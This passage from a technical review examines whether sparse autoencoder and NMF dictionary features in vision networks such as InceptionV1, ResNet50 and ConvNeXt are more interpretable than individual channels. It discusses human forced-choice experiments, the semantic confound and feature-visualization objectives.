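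Cammarata's hand-labelling could be extended to a blind comparison of randomly chosen features and channels. Each would be represented by a set of images from every activation interval, and the sets would be shuffled so that the labeller didn't know which came from features and which from channels. This would take a lot of work, since a single channel took over 800 labels, but it would estimate how often each is interpretable instead of giving a list of good cases.

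### The double-curve channel

Gorton's most striking example is mixed3b/n/359, a channel that responds to curves in two very different orientations. Of the three features with the largest weights on this channel, two are single-curve features, one for each orientation, labeled left and right in Gorton's figure. The third responds to both orientations, as the channel does.

The third feature would be unnecessary if the SAE had completely separated the two curves. Gorton suspected that it was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with higher L1 penalties. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell, while those of the left and right features rose. An L1 penalty tends to shrink all activations, so shrinkage alone would have lowered all three. The single-curve features must therefore have come to represent some of what the double-curve feature had represented.

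The obvious interpretation is that the channel mixes two features and the original penalty was too weak to separate them fully. Bricken and colleagues point out that sparsity helps stop superposition from forming again inside the dictionary. A weakly penalized SAE could well contain polysemantic features, then.

Mixing these curves may also be useful to the network. The single-curve channels in mixed3b leave gaps in the range of orientations, and Cammarata and colleagues note that double-curve channels help to fill them. If the two curves rarely appear in the same patch, the network can represent both with one channel instead of two, as the superposition hypothesis predicts.

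However, the penalty could produce the same separation even if the network treated the double curve as a single feature. For example, suppose a layer has three channels. The first responds to left and right curves, the second only to left curves, and the third only to right curves. A left curve gives the activation vector (1, 1, 0), and a right curve gives (1, 0, 1). If all directions have length 1, two dictionaries can each rebuild both vectors perfectly.

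| Dictionary | Code for a left curve | Total strength |
|---|---|---|
| Double-curve direction (1, 0, 0), plus (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) | Double-curve direction at 1, (0, 1, 0) at 1 | 2 |
| Left direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) and right direction (0.71, 0, 0.71) | Left direction at 1.41 | 1.41 |

Right curves have the same totals. Neither dictionary has any reconstruction error, so only the penalty distinguishes them, and it favours the single-curve directions. A larger λ strengthens this preference. The result doesn't depend on the particular numbers, because the length of the sum of two vectors is never greater than the sum of their lengths. If two directions often appear together, an L1 penalty favours replacing them with one combined direction, as long as the dictionary has room for it.

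This argument does not depend on how the next layer uses the first channel. If that layer used the channel only to detect a curve in either orientation, without distinguishing between the two, the activation vectors would be the same, so the SAE would learn the same left and right directions. We should therefore expect Gorton's result whether the network combines two features in the channel or uses the double curve as a single feature.

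The result shows that the layer's activations differ between the two orientations. If left and right curves produced identical vectors, no penalty could separate them. But the channel's own activation doesn't have to differ, because the difference can be in the layer's other channels.

Gorton reports only the maximum activations. The weights leading out of the double-curve channel, mixed3b/n/359, would be better evidence. If a later channel takes input from it but responds only to left curves, because other channels cancel the response to right curves, then the network is separating the mixture itself. A circle detector, by contrast, can use both orientations without separating them. The reconstruction error at each penalty would also help, by showing how much accuracy the SAE lost in exchange for a cleaner split.

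### Later layers of InceptionV1

The channels that most need explaining, such as 4e:55, are in later layers, where units respond to animals and objects. Gorton's appendix includes preliminary SAEs for mixed4e and mixed5b, but it describes only how their features are distributed across branches. In mixed5b, a small fraction of features are concentrated in the 5 × 5 branch, and most are more spread out.

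Gorton wrote about mixed5b separately in a 2024 blog post. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, says Gorton found interpretable features in polysemantic channels and a circuit connecting mixed5a to mixed5b. That implies some contrast between features and channels, but Bozoukov doesn't quantify it.

Bozoukov's study covers the five layers in between, mixed4a to mixed4e. It uses k-sparse autoencoders, which keep the $k$ largest feature strengths for each activation vector and set the rest to zero. This fixes the number of active features, so the method needs no L1 penalty. Bozoukov chose it mainly because of dead features, which rarely or never activate and can make up a large part of an ordinary SAE. The study set $k$ to 32 and used 16 times as many features as channels. It trained each SAE on a whole layer because of Gorton's findings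 about features that span branches.

*Branch Specialization* reported that branches in both early and late layers specialize, and Bozoukov looked for the same pattern in SAE features. Features concentrated in the 5 × 5 branch of mixed4a respond to complex geometric shapes. In mixed4b, many respond to animals in a particular pose or part of the picture, such as animals facing left. The features in mixed4c are more varied, and many in mixed4d and mixed4e respond to particular kinds of animal. Colour features in mixed4d tend to rely on the 1 × 1 branch instead.

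Like Gorton, Bozoukov selected dataset examples from a range of activation levels. These examples mattered more in the middle layers of InceptionV1 than in the early layers, because the synthetic images for the middle layers were often too abstract to interpret on their own. The examples suggest that SAEs can find recognizable features in the middle layers. But Bozoukov doesn't compare them with channels, so the examples don't show that the features are easier to recognize than channels in the same layers.

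Some of these features also make finer distinctions than monosemanticity requires. Olah and colleagues did not count a channel as polysemantic when it responded to dog heads facing either way, but Bozoukov's SAE for mixed4b has separate features for animals facing left and right. An SAE with 16 features per channel may be splitting categories that a person would treat as one, which could make each feature's exemplars look more uniform without separating unrelated concepts.

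Bozoukov also traced a possible circuit from the left-facing and right-facing animal features in mixed4b to an animal-face feature in mixed4c, and then to features for white fur and dog legs in mixed4d. To find these links, Bozoukov removed the activation vector most closely related to a feature, found the vector in the next layer that changed most, and looked for the feature most similar to it. Removing a whole activation vector also removes every other feature active at that position, so the link could come from one of those instead.

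### Aircraft parts in ConvNeXt

SAE studies of newer convolutional classifiers are less common. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, examined ConvNeXt-Tiny, a small version of a convolutional design from 2022. Sharma fine-tuned the ImageNet-trained network to recognize 70 families of aircraft, with 92.2% accuracy. The SAE had 8,192 features for the 768 channels of the network's final stage, which represents each image as a 7 × 7 grid of activation vectors.

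Sharma ranked features by average activation over each feature's 50 strongest patches and inspected the top 100. From these, Sharma chose eight for further tests because they were interpretable and varied. The eight include features for the windows of business jets, the struts between the wings of biplanes, and the rear landing gear of the Boeing 737.

Sharma found no perfectly monosemantic feature, even among these hand-picked cases. The landing-gear feature sometimes responds to the engine area, and a feature for the fairings under the wing also responds to parts of the fuselage. Sharma looked only at the top 50 patches, and weaker activations may well be more mixed. Gorton's features looked clean across ten intervals, but they came from early layers and responded to simpler patterns.

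The coarse grid may explain some of the mixing. Each position covers a large part of the aircraft, so one patch can include both the landing gear and an engine. The SAE may also have been less sparse than intended. Sharma's description of the training includes no safeguard, such as fixing the length of the directions, to keep the L1 penalty effective. The SAE also explained 99.8% of the variance in the activations, which would be unsurprising if the penalty had little effect.

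Sharma then tested whether the features matter to the classifier by blurring the part of the image where a feature was most active and, separately, by setting the feature to zero inside the network. The table gives averages over the eight features, and the "logit" is the network's raw score for the correct class.

| Intervention | Fall in the correct class's logit | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
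| Blur the 3 × 3 patches around the feature's strongest response | 4.50 | 22% |
| Blur 3 × 3 patches around a random position | 1.07 | 4.5% |
| Set the feature to zero at all positions | 0.098 | 0% |
| Set a random feature to zero at all positions | 0.000 | 0% |

The blurring results show that the features locate important parts of the image. They are weaker evidence about the features themselves, because blurring landing gear affects everything the network detects there. The random patches are also an easy baseline to beat, since some of them will contain sky or runway.

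Setting a feature to zero is a more direct test, but it had little effect. Sharma suggests that the classifier relies on many features, so no single one is decisive. The comparison with random features adds little, because a random feature in a sparse dictionary is usually already inactive, so setting it to zero changes nothing.

Sharma, like Bozoukov, doesn't compare the features with channels. For three of the eight features, all of the top 50 patches came from a single aircraft family. Many of the layer's 768 channels may favour particular families too, because the layer comes just before the classifier's final averaging and class scores. Sharma could easily have checked this by ranking the channels in the same way and inspecting their top 50 patches.

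## Human judgments of channels and dictionary features

Gorton, Bozoukov and Sharma each chose the features they presented and judged the exemplars themselves. In a stricter test, people with no stake in the result answer questions that have a right answer. Researchers had such a test for channels by 2020, and Colin and colleagues later used it to compare channels with dictionary features in ResNet50 and VGG16. Participants did better with dictionary features in all three experiments, by 4.4 to 8.9 percentage points. However, the features came from NMF, not an SAE, and people can pass some trials without understanding the unit at all.

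### The forced-choice task

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested how well people can predict what activates a channel in InceptionV1 (*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, 2020). In each trial, a participant saw nine strongly activating images on one side of the screen and nine of the channel's least activating images on the other. Two new photographs, the queries, appeared in the middle, one from the top of the channel's activation range and one from the bottom. The participant had to pick the one from the top, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Participants learned the right answer after each trial.

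Borowski and colleagues ranked the photographs by the channel's activation, averaged over all positions in the image. They took the photographs from ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 images and varied them between participants so that the result for a channel didn't depend on a few lucky choices.

Ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 channels and chose correctly in 92% of trials. Without reference images, they performed close to chance, so the queries alone provided little information. A follow-up with 23 people found no significant difference between experts and lay participants. Accuracy was only slightly higher for channels the researchers had hand-picked as interpretable than for random ones. Synthetic reference images helped less than photographs.

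The 92% is a best case, because Borowski and colleagues designed the task to maximize performance. In the follow-up, participants scored 73% when they saw one strongly activating photograph and no contrasting one, and 91% when they saw nine of each.

A participant can answer correctly without knowing what the channel detects. Some participants reported that if one query image looked like the least activating images, they picked the other. Borowski and colleagues looked through the trials and were "often surprised that participants identified the correct image".

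### Nine networks and harder queries

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the task on a larger scale, with more than 1,900 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk and about 84 random units from each of nine networks, including InceptionV1, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt. With photographs as references, participants answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network. Neither larger networks nor larger training sets made units easier to interpret.

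The study examined only individual units, which in convolutional networks are channels. Zimmermann and colleagues state that their method assumes networks encode features in individual units, not in combinations of units. They argue that above-chance scores give this assumption some support, but accept that these scores don't rule out other ways of encoding features.

They also tested a harder version of the task on channels from two networks, ResNet50 and a ResNet50 trained on image captions. The references stayed the same, but the queries came from less extreme parts of the activation range. Accuracy fell sharply when the queries moved from the very top of the range to the 99th percentile, even though an image there still activates the channel more strongly than 99% of images do. Accuracy fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles.

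Weaker activations may come from a different pattern, which would make the references misleading. Zimmermann and colleagues checked the distributions of activations and found a single peak that tapers off smoothly, with no separate bump for the strongest images. This makes an abrupt change in behaviour less likely but doesn't exclude a gradual one, because several patterns with overlapping strengths can also add up to one smooth peak. In either case, a score on the standard task describes little beyond the top of a unit's range.

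### How much a polysemantic channel loses

Colin and colleagues expect accuracy to fall when a unit's exemplars are heterogeneous. That is reasonable, but the fall may be small for the best-known kind of polysemantic channel. Suppose a channel's top images divide equally between $m$ unrelated patterns. A participant can match the correct query to the references if at least one of the nine shows the same pattern. The chance that none does is

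$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)^9$$

This is 0.2% for two patterns, 2.6% for three, 13% for five and 39% for ten. Channel 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs, could therefore get a nearly perfect score. For example, if the panel shows cats and cars, and the queries are a car and a bowl of soup, the car is the obvious choice.

The calculation assumes that people notice matches, and a mixed panel probably makes matches harder to notice. Still, units score low on this task mostly when their patterns are numerous or hard to see. A higher score for dictionary features is evidence that their exemplars are easier to match, but it doesn't show how many polysemantic channels the dictionary has separated.

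### Matching a dictionary feature to each channel

Colin and colleagues first released their study in 2024, revised it in March 2026, and published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* that year. For ResNet50, they started with 80 units from 43 layers that Zimmermann and colleagues had tested. When a unit was a convolution's output, they used the matching channel of the next batch normalization layer instead, because a ReLU follows that layer and NMF needs non-negative activations. For VGG16, they picked 80 channels at random from 11 layers.

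They then derived one dictionary feature from each channel:

1. Take the 300 images that activate the channel most strongly.
2. Use CRAFT to fit ten NMF directions to the activations of the channel's whole layer on those images.
3. Find the most active direction for each of the 300 images, and keep the direction that comes out on top most often.
4. Rank a pool of images by their activation along that direction, and draw the exemplars from this ranking.

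The pool in the last step consists of the 2,500 validation images that activate the original channel most and the 400 that activate it least. For channels, the strongly activating panel showed nine images drawn at random from the top 150, and the contrasting panel showed nine drawn at random from the bottom 20. Each unit had ten different sets of images.

Suppose, for example, that a channel's top 300 images consist of 140 cat faces, 100 car fronts and 60 pairs of cat legs. If NMF finds one direction for each pattern and its other seven directions fit whatever is left over, the procedure will keep the cat-face direction. The channel group will then see cats mixed with cars, while the dictionary group will see only cat faces.

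The experiment therefore compares a channel with the most common of its ten component directions. It doesn't measure how coherent the other nine are. Whether this choice gives dictionary features an unfair advantage is a separate question. Colin and colleagues wanted a one-to-one comparison and left dictionaries fitted to a layer's full activations for future work. They also checked that the chosen directions affect the class score at least as much as the channels do.

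Colin and colleagues recruited 481 people through Prolific, an online platform. Each person saw only channels or only dictionary features, and completed nine practice trials followed by 40 trials on different units. The researchers excluded people who failed the practice, missed more than one of five attention checks or took an unusual amount of time. This left 392 participants, with 133, 130 and 129 in the three experiments.

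The paper reports 16,835 responses, which probably includes those from people it excluded. That number equals 481 × 35, and 35 is the number of trials left after subtracting the five attention checks from 40. If the total does include excluded people, the 392 people in the analysis gave about 13,700 responses, or slightly under 30 per unit.

### Accuracy in the three experiments

Experiment I used the original task on ResNet50. Experiment II repeated it with contrasting images from similar categories, and Experiment III used this modified task on VGG16. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

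| Experiment | Network | Contrasting images | Channels | Dictionary features | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | Any category | 78.8% ± 1.5 | 83.5% ± 1.4 | 4.7 |
| II | ResNet50 | Similar categories | 76.2% ± 1.6 | 85.1% ± 1.4 | 8.9 |
| III | VGG16 | Similar categories | 77.1% ± 1.6 | 81.5% ± 1.5 | 4.4 |

All three differences are statistically significant. Dictionary features reduced wrong answers by 22% in Experiment I, 37% in Experiment II and 19% in Experiment III.

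It's harder to say how large this advantage is. Zimmermann and colleagues decided in advance that a 10-point difference between two networks would be practically relevant, and none of these differences is that large. The threshold was their own judgment, based on a pilot on themselves and their lab members, so I wouldn't treat it as a strict cut-off. But the fact that every difference falls below it suggests that the gains are moderate.

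Colin and colleagues measured 78.8% accuracy for ResNet50 channels and treat this as a replication of an earlier score of 83.0%, which they read off a graph by Zimmermann and colleagues. The gap of 4.2 points is nearly as large as the advantage of dictionary features in Experiment I. It could come from the different participants, the changes to some units, or the use of activations after ReLU, where the least activating images leave a channel inactive instead of pushing it below zero. These differences don't bias the comparison within an experiment, since both groups had the same conditions, but we shouldn't compare accuracies across studies.

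The confidence intervals reflect variation between participants, so other people would probably also do better on these pairs. Whether other pairs would give the same result depends on how much units differ. In the pilot by Zimmermann and colleagues, accuracy varied between units with a standard deviation of about 15 points. With 80 pairs, that much variation would give each difference a margin of error of roughly 3 to 5 points, depending on how similar in difficulty the two members of a pair are. The 8.9-point difference in Experiment II is well above this margin, but the other two differences are close to it.

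Experiments I and II also used the same ResNet50 units, so there are only two independent samples of channels, one per network. It is reassuring that both show a difference in the same direction. I think there is good evidence that this kind of NMF feature is easier to match than the channel it came from, but how much easier is much less certain.

### The semantic confound

While running Experiment I, Colin and colleagues noticed that participants could solve some trials easily without understanding what the channel responded to. In one example, the least activating images for a channel included monkeys, so a participant could rule out the query image that showed a monkey, even though it was hard to say what the strongly activating images had in common.

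The problem arises because the images come from all of ImageNet. If a channel detects fish scales, its most activating images will show fish, and its least activating images will show other things, such as dogs. A participant can sort fish from dogs without noticing the scales. Colin and colleagues call this a semantic confound, meaning that participants can use the object's category to answer a question that is supposed to depend on a visual pattern.

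In Experiment II, they tried to remove the clue by matching categories. They searched the 400 least activating images for nine with the same ImageNet labels as the strongly activating references. If they couldn't find nine, they moved up a level in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from specific to general, and searched again. After up to four rounds, they had matches for all but one unit, which they dropped from both conditions.

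They describe the fix as only partly successful, because when they checked the new trials by hand, they could still solve some from the categories alone. This could happen when a channel responds to one category. Few images of that category will be among the channel's 400 least activating ones, so the search has to move up the hierarchy. Four steps up from "Siamese cat" is "carnivore", a group that includes dogs. Both panels would then show carnivores, but a participant could still separate cats from dogs.

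The paper also describes the matching only for the nine reference images, not for the query that participants should reject. If both panels show cats but one of the queries is a truck, participants can easily eliminate the truck.

With the new panels, accuracy for channels fell from 78.8% to 76.2%, while accuracy for dictionary features rose from 83.5% to 85.1%. If the shortcut had helped both groups equally, removing it should have lowered both scores. The fall for channels is slightly larger than we'd expect from variation between participants, and the rise for dictionary features is within that variation. One explanation is that people relied on categories more often when the channel's exemplars had no obvious pattern. Similar contrasting images may also make a clear pattern easier to notice. For example, stripes are easier to notice when nine striped cats appear beside nine plain ones.

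The advantage of dictionary features nearly doubled when the shortcut became harder to use, which is evidence that the semantic confound did not create the advantage.

### Scores without useful exemplars

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) later measured how much the shortcut can help people, in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They took the ResNet50 trials of Zimmermann and colleagues and replaced the strongly activating references with images ranked 25,000th out of 50,000 in the channel's activation range, which should reveal almost nothing about what activates the channel. They kept the contrasting images and the task the same.

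Sixty-two participants answered 60.0% of 2,480 trials correctly (95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%), but they should have scored 50% if the task measured only how well people understand a unit from its exemplars. The score was 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, which is a type of network that doesn't rely on convolutions.

These results fit the earlier finding that people are close to chance when they see no references. People can't get much from the queries alone, but the least activating images let them exclude one query. The middle-ranked images may also carry a little information, in which case the part due to exclusion alone is slightly below 60%.

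If the baseline is 60% for both channels and dictionary features, rather than the 50% expected from guessing, the difference in Experiment I is still 4.7 points. But channels are then only 18.8 points above the baseline instead of 28.8, and dictionary features 23.5 instead of 33.5. The lead of dictionary features therefore grows from 16% of the channels' margin above the baseline to 25%.

Subtraction may not be the best correction, though. People presumably use exclusion when they can't recognize the pattern, not on top of recognizing it. Suppose they recognize it in a share $k$ of trials and reach the baseline accuracy $g$ in the rest. Their overall accuracy $a$ is then

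$$a = k + (1 - k)\,g, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{a - g}{1 - g}$$

With $g$ at 50%, participants in Experiment I recognized the pattern in 58% of trials for channels and 67% for dictionary features. With $g$ at 60%, the shares are 47% and 59%, so the lead of dictionary features grows from 9 points to 12. By this measure, people fail to recognize the pattern of a typical ResNet50 channel in about half of all trials.

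Both corrections assume that dictionary features have the same baseline as channels, but nobody has measured the baseline for dictionary features. Exclusion depends on how similar the least activating images are to each other and to the wrong query, and these images differ between a dictionary feature and its channel. The table shows how the result of Experiment I would change with the baseline for dictionary features, if the baseline for channels is 60%.

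| Assumed baseline for dictionary features | Lead by subtraction (points) | Lead in share of patterns recognized (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14.7 | 20 |
| 55% | 9.7 | 16 |
| 60% | 4.7 | 12 |
| 65% | −0.3 | 6 |
| 70% | −5.3 | −2 |

The lead would disappear if the baseline for dictionary features were higher than the baseline for channels by about 5 points under one calculation, or about 9 under the other. A gap of that size is plausible, since the baselines for ResNet50 and ViT-B/32 differ by 6.4 points, but there is no reason to expect one. If the baseline for dictionary features were lower than for channels, their lead would be larger than it appears.

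The 60.0% baseline also applies most directly to Experiment I, which used contrasting images from any category. The matched categories in Experiment II should make exclusion harder, so its baseline is probably lower, and its difference is the largest of the three. VGG16 has no baseline for either kind of unit. Rerunning all the conditions with middle-ranked references would be the simplest way to settle this.

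### Deeper layers

Colin and colleagues also report that dictionary features have a larger advantage in deeper layers. In Experiments II and III, they correlated the accuracy for each unit with the relative depth of its layer.

| Network | Correlation with depth, channels | Correlation with depth, dictionary features |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.09 (p = 0.4) | 0.35 (p = 0.001) |
| VGG16 | 0.24 (p = 0.04) | 0.38 (p < 0.001) |

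Only the two correlations for dictionary features remain significant after a correction for testing several correlations at once. The low correlation for ResNet50 channels agrees with Zimmermann and colleagues, who found a nonsignificant correlation of 0.16 between layer position and accuracy in the same network.

A significant correlation for one kind of unit and a non-significant one for another don't show that the two correlations differ. A rough test of the difference, treating the two sets of units as independent, gives a p-value of about 0.09 for ResNet50 and 0.3 for VGG16. It is still plausible that a dictionary would help more in late layers, where channels like 4e:55 leave more to separate. Because the units come in matched pairs, a proper test would correlate the difference within each pair with depth, which might give a clearer answer.

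The semantic confound could also produce part of the trend with depth. Units in late layers respond more to whole objects, so a direction that isolates one pattern there will often isolate one category. Its exemplars are then easy to sort by category, which the matching in Experiments II and III only partly prevents. For now, the trend is a reasonable hypothesis with some support from both networks.

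### Axis-alignment and the ranking of the two networks

ResNet50 and VGG16 score about the same on their channels (76.2% and 77.1%), but ResNet50 scores higher on dictionary features (85.1% against 81.5%). Colin and colleagues conclude that the choice of unit can change which network looks more interpretable. They suggest that ResNet50 has more superposition, which hides its advantage when people look at single channels.

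To support this, they measured how close each dictionary direction is to a single channel. For a direction $d$ in a layer with $p$ channels, the axis-alignment is

$$H(d) = \frac{\sqrt{p} - \lVert d \rVert_1 / \lVert d \rVert_2}{\sqrt{p} - 1}$$

where $\lVert d \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights and $\lVert d \rVert_2$ is the length of the direction. A direction that uses only one channel scores 1, and one that gives all channels the same weight scores 0. In the invented two-channel layer from earlier, the car direction (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.03, because it depends on both channels almost equally.

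The average score was 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16, a small but statistically significant difference. In a layer of 256 channels, a direction with equal weights on 100 channels and zero on the rest would score 0.40, and one with equal weights on about 86 channels would score 0.45. Directions in both networks are therefore spread across many channels, slightly more so in ResNet50.

Low axis-alignment means that a pattern involves many channels, but misalignment could cause this without superposition. The measure also depends on the method. NMF directions can't have negative weights, so they can't cancel out activity that many images share, and some of the spread may come from this. In the abstract of the journal version, Colin and colleagues more cautiously call the result "consistent with more distributed and potentially more superposed representations".

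The change in ranking is less certain than the advantage of dictionary features. The reported p-value for ResNet50's 3.6-point lead is 0.016, which corresponds to a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give 0.032. The two networks also had different sets of units. In addition, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* shows that the baseline depends on the network. Zimmermann and colleagues had found ResNet50 slightly ahead of ViT-B/32, at 83% against 80%, but the order reverses if we subtract each network's baseline. The same could happen with VGG16. Colin and colleagues are right that a comparison based on channels alone can mislead, but these data don't establish that ResNet50 is the more interpretable network.

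### No equivalent test of SAE features

All of this evidence concerns NMF, fitted ten directions at a time to images selected using one channel, so we can't infer from it how people would judge the features of an SAE. An SAE with thousands of features, trained on a whole layer, might separate patterns better, or it might split them so finely that people can't tell neighbouring features apart.

A limited search found no study in which people judged SAE features against channels in a convolutional network, though one may exist. Klindt and colleagues found that SAE directions score higher than channels, but they used an automated score.

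The closest human evidence comes from *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, which tested SAE features in six vision transformers. Participants saw a feature's exemplars, with heatmaps showing where it was active, and then clicked where they expected to find it in a single new image. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the networks' median scores ranged from 71 to 86. In other trials, people described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence. Confidence was a poor guide to performance on the clicking task, since people were most confident about features from DINOv2, which had the lowest score.

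People can therefore learn where many SAE features will appear. But the study didn't test people on channels, so we can't tell whether they would have done worse with channels from the same networks.

The best-known human comparison of SAE features with individual neurons comes from a language model. In Bricken et al., coauthor Adam Jermyn rated features and neurons without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could form no hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, and he considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. He rated examples from the whole activation range, not only the top. But there was only one rater, who scored 162 features and neurons, and the gap is far larger than any in the image experiments. We shouldn't expect a result about neurons in a small language model to carry over to channels in an image classifier, where people already score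 about 80% on the forced-choice task.

Cost may be one reason the experiment is missing. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units would take over 200,000 responses and about $25,000, and a dictionary can have many times more features than a layer has channels. Comparing averages is much cheaper because it needs only a sample of units. In a pilot for *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, testing a random 30 of 80 units gave a steadier estimate of the average than testing all 80 with only three trials each on a single set of images. A study could therefore randomly sample a few hundred SAE features and channels from the same layers of InceptionV1, mix them together and use the clicking task for both.

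## Feature visualizations of channels and dictionary features

Photographs can't always show which part of an image a unit responds to. Dog eyes usually appear with dog faces, so a set of dog photographs fits an eye detector as well as a face detector. A feature visualization could distinguish the two, because an optimizer builds the image from scratch and should add only what raises the activation. Several groups have tested how much such images help people understand channels. Visualizing an SAE feature is more complicated, because "what raises the activation" can mean two different things.

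### Optimizing an image for a channel

The optimizer usually starts from random noise. It calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the channel's activation, changes all the pixels slightly to increase it, and repeats this many times. For channel $k$, the goal is

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} a_{k,p}(x) - \gamma R(x)\right]$$

where $a_{k,p}(x)$ is the channel's activation at position $p$, $P$ is the number of positions, $R(x)$ is a penalty for unnatural images and $\gamma$ is the weight of the penalty. Borowski and colleagues used this average over positions for their synthetic images.

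The penalty, or regularizer, is needed because a huge number of images activate any given channel strongly, and most of them look like noise. A common regularizer penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels. Another approach shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly at each step, which favours only patterns that still activate the channel after these changes. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin et al., 2023) describes a stronger option, searching only among images that a generative model can produce. The results look realistic, but it is hard to tell what came from the network and what from the generative model.

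A regularized image activates the unit less than an unregularized one could. Fel and colleagues measured this on a vision transformer by removing their regularizing steps one at a time. Without random crops and added noise, the target class's logit more than doubled, from about 5 to 11.7, but the images looked less like real members of the class. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016), some images for the "grocery store" output of an AlexNet-like network showed rows of produce, and the network classified them as "custard apple" or "fig" first and "grocery store" second. A visualization therefore depends on both the unit and the regularizer, so a comparison of channels with dictionary features has to use the same regularizer for both.

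### Optimizing an image for a direction

For a direction $u$, the weighted sum of the channels replaces the single channel:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} u\cdot a_p(x) - \gamma R(x)\right]$$

Here $a_p(x)$ is the whole activation vector at position $p$. If $u$ has a weight of 1 on one channel and 0 on the rest, this is the channel objective. If $u$ has negative weights, the optimizer also pushes those channels' activations down.

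We can visualize an SAE feature using either its encoder weights or its decoder weights, which Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) write as separate matrices in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*. We can maximize the encoder's output, $f_i(x)$, which measures how active the feature is, or the dot product with the decoder direction, $d_i$, which is what the feature contributes to the reconstruction.

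These targets can favour different images. Suppose two features have unit decoder directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, with cosine similarity 0.6. A suitable encoder for the first feature is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.75\,x_2)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two channel activations.

| Image contains | Activation vector | Dot product with $d_1$ | Encoder output for feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
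| First pattern at strength 5 | (5, 0) | 5 | 5 |
| Second pattern at strength 10 | (6, 8) | 6 | 0 |
| Both | (11, 8) | 11 | 5 |

The dot product is higher for an image that contains only the wrong pattern at strength 10 than for one that contains only the right pattern at strength 5. It is highest when both are present, so an optimizer that maximizes the dot product can raise it further by adding the wrong pattern. Adding that pattern doesn't change the encoder's output, so a decoder visualization could look mixed even if the feature is monosemantic as measured by the encoder's output.

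The encoder is not always the safer target, though. It cancels the second pattern exactly in this example, but it cannot do so for every pattern at once when the dictionary has many more directions than the layer has channels, so the SAE has to rely partly on a threshold. Suppose the encoder is $\mathrm{ReLU}(d_1\cdot x - 6)$ instead. The second pattern at strength 10 still gives 0, but at strength 20 it gives 6. If the second pattern never exceeds strength 10 in photographs, this threshold works well for them. An optimizer is not restricted to that range, so it could find an image of the second pattern that activates the first feature strongly.

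The encoder and the dot product also differ in two practical ways. First, ReLU makes the encoder's output exactly zero for many images, perhaps including the initial noise, and the gradient is then zero, so the optimizer can't improve the image. Maximizing the value before ReLU avoids this. Second, we can average the activation vectors over positions before or after taking the dot product with $d_i$ and get the same result, but the order matters for the encoder, because a pattern that fills half the image can exceed the threshold at its own positions but fall below it in the average.

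Gorton doesn't specify the target for the visualizations. Before making them, Gorton corrected small errors in the copy of InceptionV1 in Lucent, a visualization library. The errors were in the normalization layers and significantly changed the network's behaviour. NMF has no trained encoder, so the choice of target doesn't arise in the same way. Fel and colleagues visualized CRAFT's NMF directions in ResNet50 by optimizing each image to match the direction's activation pattern. They published these images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes beside patches of real photographs.

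### How a clean image can hide a second pattern

An optimizer stops when small changes to the image no longer increase the channel's activation. If a channel reaches 10 for a cat face and 9.5 for a car front, the optimizer may produce a clear cat and never a car. The picture shows that cats activate the channel, but it doesn't rule out other things. Running the optimizer again from different noise may not reveal the car, since Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work in which different starting points usually led to the same image. Different parts of one image can also drift towards different patterns, which Nguyen and colleagues think is why older visualizations often had unnatural colours and fragments that didn't fit together.

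One remedy is to optimize several images at once and penalize them for being similar. In general form, the goal is

$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_n}\; \sum_j A(x_j) \;-\; \mu \sum_{j<l} s(x_j, x_l)$$

where $A$ is the regularized objective for one image, $s$ is a measure of similarity and $\mu$ is its weight. The dissimilar images of unit 4e:55 in *Feature Visualization* came from a diversity term of this kind.

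A second pattern appears only if the similarity penalty's weight $\mu$ is large enough. Suppose a channel's activation reaches 10 for cats and 8 for cars, and that similarity is 1 for two images of the same pattern and 0 otherwise. Two cats score $20 - \mu$, and a cat and a car score 18, so the car appears only if $\mu$ is above 2. If cars reached only 3, $\mu$ would have to be above 7. A weight that large would also make the images of a monosemantic unit differ, for example in their backgrounds. Diverse images therefore reveal strong alternatives more reliably than weak ones.

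Nguyen and colleagues took a different approach, which uses real images to choose the starting points:

1. Collect images that activate the unit. For a hidden unit, they took the top 1,000 of 50,000 validation images.
2. Record the network's activation vector for each image, and use PCA followed by t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together, to arrange the images on a two-dimensional map.
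3. Divide the map into clusters with k-means. They used ten clusters for the output units.
4. Average the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster, and start the optimizer from that blurry average instead of from noise.

For the "bell pepper" output, this gave separate images of a single red pepper, several red peppers, and green peppers on the plant. For the "movie theater" output, it gave images of rows of seats and of the outside of the building by day and by night. They found this variety in every layer, with more in later layers.

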